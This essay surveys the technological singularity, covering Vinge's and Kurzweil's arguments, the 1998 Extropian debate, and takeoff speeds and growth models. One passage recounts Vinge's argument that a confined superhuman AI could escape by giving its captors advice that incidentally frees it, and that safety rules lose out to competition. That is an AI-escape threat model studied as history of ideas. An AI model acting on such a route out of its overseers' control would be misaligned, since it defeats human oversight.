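# The technological singularity in transhumanist thought and its relation to AI takeoff

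## What the singularity means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is the hypothetical arrival of intelligence greater than any human's, together with the upheaval that many writers expect to follow. The idea developed within transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of body and mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom joined the transhumanists as a young man, and *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, the New Yorker's profile of him, describes the movement as fractious and nearly utopian. Its members expected accelerating technology to bring drastic social, economic and biological change, and thought these changes might converge at a single moment.

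A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or made by them, whose abilities far exceed those of any present human. A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the passage from AI at roughly the human level to AI far beyond it. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who made the singularity famous, distinguished soft and hard takeoffs in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005). In his account, a soft takeoff lasts years, and people may not agree on when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning.

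Much of the early argument took place among the Extropians, a mainly American circle of transhumanists who gathered in the 1990s around the philosopher Max More, the magazine *Extropy* and an email list. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, a growth in order, intelligence and vitality. They talked about the singularity constantly but did not agree on what it was. In *The Singularity*, an entry on his Transhuman Page, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who ran one of the movement's main websites, wrote that transhumanists had no clear definition. He wrote that they usually meant a time when change becomes too fast for us to imagine its results and humanity becomes posthumanity.

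### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well. The function 1/x has one at zero, because its value grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and is undefined at zero itself. Physicists use the word for places such as the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give infinite answers. Most take these infinities as a sign that the equations no longer describe what is there.

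People often explain the technological singularity by pointing to exponential growth, but exponential growth has no singularity in the mathematical sense, which would require a quantity to become infinite at a finite time. Something that starts at size 1 and keeps doubling grows exponentially if every doubling takes the same amount of time, and its size is finite at every moment. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and the size grows without limit as the end of that period approaches.

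| Doublings so far | Size | Years elapsed if every doubling takes one year | Years elapsed if each doubling takes half as long as the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 1.998 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 1.999998 |

Under exponential growth, which has a steady doubling time, the size passes a million in year 20 and is finite in every later year. No year on that curve is special. A chart of the first ten years seems to shoot upwards at about year 7, and a chart of the first twenty at about year 17, because the apparent bend depends on where the chart stops. With a shrinking doubling time, infinitely many doublings fit inside two years. The size then grows without limit and has no defined value at the end of year 2, which is called a finite-time singularity.

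The general rule, which Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, takes from the economics of growth, concerns how strongly a quantity feeds its own increase. If the speed of growth is proportional to the quantity itself, growth is exponential and stays finite. If the speed is proportional to the quantity raised to any power above one, the model reaches infinity at a definite date. (The last column of the table corresponds to a power of two.)

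Hardly anyone believes that a real technology will become infinite, and Sandberg complains that critics who assume otherwise dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. A model with a finite-time singularity can still fit the years before the singularity well, until some factor it omits becomes dominant. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge explained that he meant the point where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it, not a point where something becomes infinite. He conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness. One of the critics, Peter McCluskey, proposed "the transcendence" instead, which Vinge rather liked, apart from its religious overtones.

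The comparison with black holes also implies a limit on prediction, though the closer analogy here is with the event horizon, the boundary from behind which no light can reach an outside observer. A blog article, *the technological singularity definition* (2016), states that we cannot foresee what follows the emergence of superintelligence, just as we cannot look into a black hole from outside. The analogy is loose because general relativity explains why no signal crosses the horizon outwards, whereas the limit on foreseeing what better minds will do is a conjecture that needs an argument.

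An older use of the word also linked it with prediction, but did not involve greater intelligence. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* traces it to the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote of "singular points" such as a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, or the spark that sets fire to a forest. Nobody can predict which of two valleys the rock will fall into, because a push too small to notice decides it. The practical lesson is to act early, while a small push can still change the outcome.

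### What von Neumann said

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe technological progress comes from a conversation with John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the first computers. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, recorded it in a 1958 tribute in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, the year after von Neumann's death. Ulam wrote that they had discussed the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which made humanity seem to be "approaching some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

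That single sentence is weak evidence because it is a recollection of a conversation and leaves unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity." "Essential singularity" is a mathematical term for a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, but the sentence makes equal sense if "essential" has its everyday meaning.

Ulam's sentence doesn't mention machines more intelligent than people. In *Technological Singularity*, the essay that spread the modern idea, Vinge (1993) quotes the remark and comments that von Neumann appears to have had normal progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of new technology that people would never properly absorb. He also cited I. J. Good, who came closer to this view in 1965 by arguing that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could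 design still better machines. The idea therefore had two versions before it had a settled name, and von Neumann's could come true through faster progress alone, even if humans remained the most intelligent beings.

Later writers broadened the term again. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) describe the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation, and they mention robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology alongside AI. The rise of farming would arguably fit this description too. In his 2005 talk, Vinge considered farming, fire and the printing press as comparisons, but thought the closest analogy was perhaps the rise of humankind among the animals.

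### Keeping the claims apart

In 1998, Bostrom drew up one of the first careful lists of what people meant by "singularity" and found at least three distinct claims: that technological progress will become so fast that its curve looks almost vertical ("verticality"), that minds far better than ours will exist ("superintelligence"), and that we cannot know what the world will be like afterwards ("unpredictability"). Vinge seemed to hold all three, and Bostrom asked which belonged to the definition. If progress became nearly vertical and superintelligence arrived, but people had foreseen the result quite well, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was partly wrong about it. Bostrom called the choice purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

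Vinge answered that he saw near-vertical progress as only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. This explains why he agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) would not bring about a singularity without superintelligence. Without it, he expected the design problems to grow so complex that overall progress would level off.

Sandberg divided the subject differently in the scheme that was current at the time. In the "transcension", people turn themselves into something entirely different, for instance by moving their minds into computers. The "prediction horizon" is the date after which we can no longer understand much of what happens. The "inflexion point" is when progress is fastest, after which it slows because long-term growth follows an S-shaped curve. The Extropians' own list of frequently asked questions used this last definition,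 so two members of the same mailing list could both announce that the singularity was coming while one expected change to run away afterwards and the other expected it to slow down. Yudkowsky (2007) dismissed the inflexion point because he saw it as a definition with no argument attached, from which nothing interesting follows.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had been a fervent advocate of the singularity on the Extropians' list, divided the field into schools of thought. For each school, he distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one.

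| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can date future inventions with fair precision |
| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make a future different in kind from the present | Nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable |
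| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make minds smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size on average, and superintelligence follows rapidly |

He placed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolates exponential trends in technology, in the first school, Vinge in the second, and Good and himself in the third. The "more than one" in the last row is the same threshold as in a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each split atom causes on average fewer than one further split and keeps growing if it causes more.

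Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecast contradicts the event horizon because it predicts what a world with such minds will be like. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because minds running at the speed of transistors should make progress depart from the old trend. Nobody can consistently hold all of the strong claims, although popular accounts often combine them.

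People have also accepted some of the modest claims without the others. Bostrom took superintelligence and near-vertical progress seriously but was not at all sure that the future would be unpredictable. Max More had no doubt that AI would reach the human level and expected progress to accelerate, but he rejected a sudden break. Someone who follows von Neumann can accept acceleration without making any claim about superhuman minds. Evidence for one claim also need not support the others. If each generation of AI systems sped up AI research more than the last, the case for an intelligence explosion would be stronger, but we would have learned little about how quickly hospitals or power grids would change as a result, and nothing about whether people could understand the outcome.

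By 2009 Sandberg had counted nine meanings of "singularity", including a crisis caused by growing complexity and a shift to a new form of social organisation. He thought most of them fell into the major groupings of accelerating change, prediction horizon, and intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, and he credited Bostrom with seeing this first. Unlike the earlier schemes, Sandberg's also distinguished a local singularity, in which one small group or system races ahead, from a global one, in which the whole economy advances.

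Another approach is to ask why the claims attract people, which is a separate question from whether they are true. Mareš (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, interprets the singularity as a myth of digital culture that renews religious hopes of salvation. Yudkowsky had already complained of readers who pick up only this "geek religion" and none of the actual theses. Vinge was more relaxed about it. He suspected that he himself had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need, and he thought this was a reason to be aware of his own bias.

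### The discussion of 1998

Bostrom's list and many of the objections to Vinge come from one exchange. The economist Robin Hanson organised it because he found that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any single point well. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, including Hanson, and Vinge replied to each. Vinge and the commentators then debated the idea on the Extropians' email list from 6 to 20 September 1998, and anyone else could join.

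The thirteen people who answered were mostly transhumanists and science-fiction writers, not a cross-section of expert opinion. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long were also invited, but none of them is among the thirteen. The group's makeup influenced its objections. Vinge remarked that the most common objection he met elsewhere was that machines could never equal human minds, whereas these commentators mostly accepted that machines could and disputed his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. The exchange is therefore good evidence of where people sympathetic to the idea disagreed, but not of how many specialists accepted its premises.

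Under this pressure, Vinge reduced his position to two statements, which Hanson (1998) forwarded to the list in *Singularity* on 16 September. The first was that superhuman intelligence could plausibly emerge if technical progress continued for another few years. The second was that its existence would bring forms of progress qualitatively less understandable than past advances. "Less understandable" is much weaker than "unknowable", and neither statement mentions speed. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) republished eight of the thirteen comments as a book chapter. It omitted Yudkowsky's, in which he declared that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity.

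## Vernor Vinge: greater-than-human minds as the limit of prediction

According to Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his first piece in print on the singularity was an opinion column for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He set out the full argument ten years later at a symposium that a NASA research centre sponsored. There Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The essay moves around a good deal, but its argument has four steps:

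1. Technology will probably produce minds greater than any human's within a few decades, because several lines of research could each do it.
2. Such minds would drive progress much faster than people can, including progress in making still better minds.
3. People cannot foresee the resulting world, because its most important actors would be beyond their understanding.
4. If the change is possible, competition will bring it about, and nobody could safely confine the minds that result.

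### Four routes to a greater mind

Vinge thought researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with the people using them, might also "wake up" as a single superhuman mind. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

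Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since if one failed, the others would remain open. But a long stall in hardware progress would hold back all four. He based his forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware and acknowledged that AI, networks and interfaces all depend on it. In notes he added to the essay in 2003, he wrote that the biological route depends on hardware too, though indirectly.

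Vinge also hardly defended one step in the AI route, the step from human-level machines to more intelligent ones. He admitted that people disagreed about whether a machine could ever equal a human mind, but if one could, he saw "little doubt" that people could build more intelligent ones soon after. Max More accepted that machines could reach human level but doubted this next step. Vinge replied in 1998 that most people he met doubted that machines could reach human level at all, which doesn't answer More's objection.

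Vinge (2010) later revised the list, replacing the separate biological route with "Digital Gaia", a world so full of tiny networked sensors and processors that together they amount to a superhuman mind. He still regarded the variety of routes as one of the strongest arguments for the singularity and noted that hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on them, many without knowing it.

### Why progress would speed up

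Vinge based his claim about speed on an analogy with evolution. Animals can solve new problems, but often only as fast as natural selection works. Selection tests each variation in the real world, and animals with bad designs die. Humans can run the test in their heads. Someone who imagines a plank breaking can look for a thicker one before stepping on it. Vinge estimated that people can therefore solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought machines would open a gap as large as the one between humans and other animals if they could simulate the world much faster than brains can.

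The analogy gives one example of adaptation becoming far faster because trial and error moved from the world into a model of the world. It shows that the pace of one era need not limit the next, but we can't infer from it how large the next jump would be. It also assumes that slow thinking is the main limit on progress and that simulation can replace most experiments. If thinking takes nine-tenths of the time in a research project and laboratory work takes the rest, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times faster, unless it also reduced the amount of laboratory work needed.

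Hanson challenged Vinge on this point in September 1998. He read the analogy as a claim that progress speeds up as processors get faster, and he raised two facts that did not fit. Economic growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years, although human brains ran no faster. Computers then became vastly faster during the twentieth century, but growth hardly changed.

The programmer Hal Finney defended Vinge in the exchange of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He thought Hanson had oversimplified the relationship. Machine simulations, he argued, could be larger and more detailed than human ones as well as faster, and they might have little effect until they passed some threshold. Total computing power was still small compared with that of human brains, but on the trends of the time it would dominate within a few decades. If computers also acquired human-like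 methods for solving problems, humanity's problem-solving ability might grow in proportion.

Hanson found this a plausible way to think about growth but was not sure that it was fast enough. If total computing power kept growing at its existing rate and the economy grew with it, output would double about every two years. That would be extraordinary by any historical standard, but Vinge had written of what might happen "a day or two" after the event. Finney also suspected that economic growth might be the wrong measure, because laboratories could produce ideas far faster than society could take them up. Hanson answered that economies have always had more ideas than they can use.

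Hanson's two facts are evidence against a simple rule linking growth to processor speed, but not against a threshold that computers had yet to reach. Finney didn't estimate where that threshold lay, however, so nobody could have tested it in 1998.

### A faster mind and a better one

Vinge distinguished two ways in which a mind could exceed ours. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a human's that runs faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a mind of a better kind. To explain the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's experience would add up to a single human insight, but added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

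Speed alone could still make a mind formidable. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly, so that ten years of planning an escape would take little more than five minutes of their time. But he expected a weakly superhuman mind to "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. At that speed, three weeks would amount to more than 57,000 years of thinking, and elsewhere in the essay he supposed that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

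Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about the strong kind. The distinction affects his two main conclusions. Minds that were merely fast could make progress much quicker, but they would still have human motives and produce ideas that people could follow, given enough time. Only strong superhumanity supports his other conclusion, that people could not understand the outcome. His dog example illustrates this claim but does not prove it, because it assumes that humans would compare to better minds as dogs compare to humans, which Hanson and others disputed.

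Vinge did describe some features he expected strong superhumanity to have. Such minds could exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. In a 1996 essay attached to his reply to the commentators, Vinge looked for precedents in bacteria and corporations. Bacteria pass genes between what we call species, so a losing strain may contribute to later solutions. Companies merge and split, and what the losers knew often survives. He pictured billions of connected nodes, many of them superhuman, whose identities kept changing as their connections did.

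This undermines the idea of a lasting self, which is why he found it so strange even in its kindest form. He had also given a fairly detailed picture of a world that he said was, in a sense, beyond human knowing. He was aware of this tension, and introduced the essay to the commentators as one possible "flavor of unknowability", with a joking "sic" after the phrase.

Vinge saw the limits of weak superhumanity in uploading, the transfer of a human mind into a computer. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians' list, he pointed out that uploading avoids most people's arguments that machine minds are impossible. But in its most conservative form, it would only make people think faster. They would not become much greater within themselves, although outsiders would have to deal with a form of superhumanity.

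### The opaque wall

Vinge thought science-fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel the effect. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in specific terms what technology could do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", he wrote. They had once been able to set their most extravagant inventions millions of years ahead. Now their most careful extrapolations led to superhuman minds within decades, and they could no longer say what the characters would want or do after that. Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to posthuman times, and now even an empire of a few planets did. In 2003 he reported that his colleagues had a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible, or for keeping them safely away from the plot.

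He used one of these tricks in his own novels. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* and related stories, he divided the galaxy into zones, and technology in the "Slow Zone" can never progress beyond a certain level. He told Hanson that this let him try out the different possibilities.

The wall is weak evidence about the future. Novelists need characters whom readers can follow, so a world may be impossible to write stories about but still predictable in many other respects. Damien Sullivan made a related point in the 1998 debate. He suggested that if the singularity is just the point where writers can no longer imagine stories, it could arrive when humans dissolve into a soup of shared thinking abilities, even if an economist saw only a modest rise in national output. Sullivan also argued that companies and markets already do things that no single mind can grasp, so if the singularity is defined by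 superhuman accomplishments, it happened long ago.

### Why Vinge expected neither a ban nor a prison to work

Vinge allowed that the singularity might be impossible, but he was sure that if it was possible, it would happen, even if every government understood the danger and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one merely ensures that someone else gets it first. This argument is strong where rivals can work in secret, but it assumes that they always can. Vinge did not discuss the case where governments can check one another's compliance, in which a country that stopped would not necessarily give another the advantage.

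Vinge also argued against confinement. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman machines were coming and thought people could use them safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge used his example of the prisoner to argue against physical confinement. The captors keep the prisoner because they want useful advice, and over what feels to him like years, he can find advice that incidentally sets him free. The argument requires only weak superhumanity, but it assumes that the mind wants to leave and that its captors act on advice they haven't fully checked.

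Vinge also based his objection to built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, on competition. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that people would choose the more capable version. This objection depends on how much ability the rules take away, because owners would lose little by choosing a safe machine if it were nearly as able as a dangerous one.

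Vinge thought the results could be very bad. Human extinction was one possibility, but perhaps not the most frightening. Superhuman minds might use human-level ones as components, some of them so single-minded that today they would belong in a mental hospital. He still thought people had some influence, because they would start the process. Their early actions might make it less destructive, though he conceded that nobody might know which actions were right.

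### People as their own successors

Vinge had the most hope for intelligence amplification (IA), by which he meant increasing human intelligence through computers, networks and interfaces. He thought it was very likely a much easier way to reach superhumanity than AI alone. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human case, and building on a working mind ought to be easier than discovering what a mind is and then making one from nothing. Much of this work was already being done without superhumanity as its goal. He thought someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get a top score on any written intelligence test.

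Some of his proposals were close to ordinary computer science. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and suggested software that would help a group of people think better than its members could separately. His more ambitious proposals included direct links to the brain. A link carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick words from menus. A connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. He also suggested giving developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures, though he did not expect early success.

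IA also appeals to transhumanists because it would let people become superhuman themselves. If an AI project succeeds, the superhuman minds will not be human, and humans can only hope to be treated well. Vinge's first wish for the best possible singularity was that humans would be their own successors, so that knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. In this best case, those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly.

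It would also change who finds the future incomprehensible. Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, argued that the singularity is a horizon that recedes as people approach it, since each increase in their intelligence lets them see further. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see it that way. He preferred "singularity" because "horizon" suggests that the same person completes the journey. An embryo becomes a child, and the child includes everything the embryo was, but calling the child an improved embryo understates the change. A person who lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, and might end up with little fellow-feeling for the person they once were.

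Vinge also did not think that IA was clearly safe. One of his readers warned him in 1993 that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". A machine designed from scratch might be gentler than an enhanced human, whose ancestors spent millions of years treating competition as deadly. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, accepted this objection as valid and proposed encouraging public research and spreading the benefits to as many people as possible. Enhanced researchers might not slow the transition, but they could keep up with it and retain some control. By 2010 he doubted that extreme IA would be especially safe if it came abruptly, and he put his hope in a gradual version.

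### What remained in 1998

By September 1998 Vinge had reduced his thesis to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that progress after it would be harder to understand. He called the second "very credible" but admitted that his intuition still favoured the stronger version, for which he had no decisive argument.

Vinge sorted the possibilities into scenarios with no singularity (or none that people could recognise), a hard takeoff or a soft takeoff. He ranked the outcomes as they seemed to him on 15 September 1998, but called it "really foolish" to bet.

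| Rank | Outcome | How it would come about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very hard takeoff | Through "fine-grained distribution", the approach that he later called Digital Gaia |
| 2 | No singularity | Programmers never learn to manage the complexity of very large systems |
| 3 (tied) | Intelligence amplification | Perhaps slow to develop, then possibly explosive |
| 3 (tied) | "Metaman" | People and machines grow into one global superorganism, probably with a gentle takeoff |

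Vinge gave no probabilities, so first place does not necessarily mean that he thought a very hard takeoff was more likely than not. The four do not include a dedicated AI project, although he thought AI had a high chance of leading to a hard takeoff if it succeeded.

Vinge placed "no singularity" high because he worried about software. He half-jokingly proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which makes the maximum effectiveness of software proportional to the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount to what software can do, so exponentially improving computers would give only linear gains and the runaway would never start. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of "effectiveness". In 2003 he nevertheless said that the strongest argument against the singularity was the failure to organise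 powerful hardware into a superhuman whole.

Vinge expected a hard takeoff but hoped for a soft one, which he said would be "ever so much safer". His worst case was a hard takeoff during an arms race. Two countries, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win permanently, would spy on each other with ever better technology and take enormous risks in the final hours. His 2003 notes defined a hard takeoff as a transition to superhuman control that takes a few hundred hours, and a soft takeoff as one that takes decades or even more than a century. These definitions did not cover a transition of, say, three years, but in a 2005 talk he counted any transition that takes years as soft.

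Hanson gave up about half an hour after forwarding the ranking. He had organised the discussion around Vinge because he thought Vinge had a specific concept and a supporting analysis. Now the singularity seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would come, but these were no longer part of the concept, and in Hanson's view Vinge would not elaborate on or defend them. Hanson had earlier identified timing as the central issue, since most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman minds might transform the world within a billion years, and Vinge was radical in suggesting that it could take just a few. Yudkowsky, whom Hanson quoted on the list, thought Vinge's view was correct but too abstract to debate without a specific model.

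Hanson was a little unfair, since Vinge had offered the evolutionary analogy as his reason for expecting a fast transition. But the analogy doesn't imply a particular rate, and both of the remaining statements are as consistent with a transition lasting a century as with one lasting a weekend.

Vinge still thought the change could be fast. In a 2008 essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he imagined a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. As reasons, he cited the rise of humans among the animals and Slammer, a computer worm that spread across the internet in 2003 faster than people could react. Slammer shows how quickly a finished program can copy itself through existing machines, but the worm never had to improve its own code, and finding a better design for a mind is a different task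 from copying.

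## Ray Kurzweil: accelerating technology and the merging of people with machines

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for machines that read print aloud and recognise speech, based his argument on a long-term trend, whereas Vinge based his on the arrival of a new kind of mind. Kurzweil thinks technology has been accelerating for as long as it has existed, and that one result of this acceleration will be minds greater than ours. He also expects people to become those minds by joining their brains to computers.

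### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and claims that both speed up because each stage produces tools that make the next stage faster. The first cells took billions of years to evolve. DNA then gave evolution a record of what had worked, and by the Cambrian explosion, when animal body plans took shape, major steps took only tens of millions of years. As a modern example, he wrote in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now use computers to work out many details of the next generation.

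Kurzweil adds a second feedback loop. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it, so the growth rate itself rises. He calls the result "double" exponential growth.

Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves forever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. A new method then takes over. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide, but he thought computing would keep improving, probably through three-dimensional chips.

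A series of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each new method arrives in time and raises the limit by a similar multiple. Kurzweil's evidence is that this had already happened at least four times in computing. That is a fair reason to expect another new method, but we can't infer from it when that method will arrive.

He also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He therefore concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, compared with about 25 in the twentieth. Continuous doubling gives closer to 15,000; his figure seems to apply each decade's final rate to the whole decade. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to measure a year of progress across all technology.

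### The price of computing

Kurzweil had better data on computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000, adjusted for inflation, would buy for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Exponential growth gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his line curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

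His model uses two quantities. V is computing power per unit of cost, and W is the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the power available:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. To get something faster, he adds spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially at its own rate g:

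dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂N₀e^(gt) W

The growth rate of W is now c₁c₂N₀e^(gt), which itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil made a slip in solving this equation. The solution he printed simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises only by a fixed amount each year. The formula that he fitted to the data is a true double exponential, however:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

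| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000, from the formula | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | about 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | about 10²⁶ | 8 months |

Kurzweil put one human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. On this estimate, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and ten billion brains around 2049.

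The doubling time shrinks but never reaches zero, so the formula has no finite-time singularity. Kurzweil's verbal argument implies faster growth than his equations do. He says that people spend more on computing because it has improved, but in his model spending rises over time regardless of improvement. If spending were proportional to V instead, W would grow at a rate proportional to its square and reach infinity in a finite time.

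### Is it a law?

Alexander Chislenko, a commentator in the 1998 exchange on Vinge, had already objected to this kind of reasoning. He wrote that projecting a trend without analysing its mechanism is a mental exercise and doesn't establish a law. He had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

Randy Isaac of IBM suggested that Moore's law might be only a set of industry expectations and goals. Kurzweil answered that it was one case of a wider mechanism, the feedback in his equations. But the equations assume that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, represented by c₂. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, c₂ falls over time, and growth can slow even as computers improve. The fit to past prices doesn't test this assumption separately, because a faster rise in spending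 could have offset a fall in c₂.

Chislenko also thought that people choose what to measure by what is growing fastest at the time. In his account, they watched population until its growth slowed, and then energy use until that slowed too. Next they watched expansion into space, but they switched to computer memory and speed before it had slowed. Each time, all of history seemed to lead up to whatever they were measuring. Someone extrapolating from the Moon landing in 1969, for example, would have expected large lunar bases, but after 1972 nobody landed there for more than fifty years.

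Lists of historical milestones have a similar bias. We remember recent inventions in more detail than ancient ones, so the gaps between entries shrink towards the present no matter when we write the list. Even Kurzweil's computing series changes its measure partway. From 2000 onwards, he counts the simpler calculations used in neural networks, which he says cost at least 100 times less than conventional ones. He estimates that this brings the later milestones forward by about six years.

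Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that real growth is S-shaped. If so, a quantity at the apparent "knee" of its curve can grow only about another hundredfold. Kurzweil answers such objections by arguing that each method has limits but the process as a whole is hardly limited at all. He contrasts rabbits in a new habitat, which run out of food, with technology, which draws on its own growing stock of tools and on human ingenuity. He agreed that matter and energy can support only so much computation but thought we would not approach that limit for a century or more. Past data cannot settle the disagreement, because the early part of a very large S-curve looks just like an exponential.

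Kurzweil has since changed his description of the curve. In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he called it "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" and said that computing had improved at the same exponential rate for 81 years. This describes a constant growth rate, whereas in 2001 he had presented a rising growth rate as a surprising discovery. If the newer description is right, the fitted formula's predictions are wrong, even where the formula matched twentieth-century data.

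### What happens in 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expects a machine to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to arrive in 2045. The first date concerns what one machine can do, while the second depends on how much machine intelligence civilisation has in total and how far people have merged with it. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* illustrates the difference with the film *2001*, comparing his singularity to the journey beyond Jupiter at the end rather than to HAL, the talking computer.

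Kurzweil knew that fast hardware would not be enough for human-level AI, and in 2001 he expected to get the software largely by studying the brain. The genome contains only about a billion bytes, and he estimated that the brain's initial design takes up about 100 million bytes once repetition is removed, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. He predicted that microscopic robots in the brain's capillaries would scan the details by about 2030. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing data with insight: sequencing genomes had become exponentially cheaper, but our understanding of genetics had grown slowly. The genome's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to work out what the design does.

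Kurzweil thinks that once a machine equals a human, it will necessarily go further, because machines can copy what they learn. His team spent years training one research computer to recognise continuous speech, and any personal computer could then download the result in seconds.

Kurzweil calculates the 2045 date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and AI Impacts reconstructs his calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If a trillion dollars a year were spent on computers, one year's new computers would then perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly Kurzweil's figure for all human brains combined. By 2045, the yearly addition would be about a billion times greater. AI Impacts concludes that the date rests largely on extrapolating hardware trends and on a guess about how much computing power would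 greatly disrupt society.

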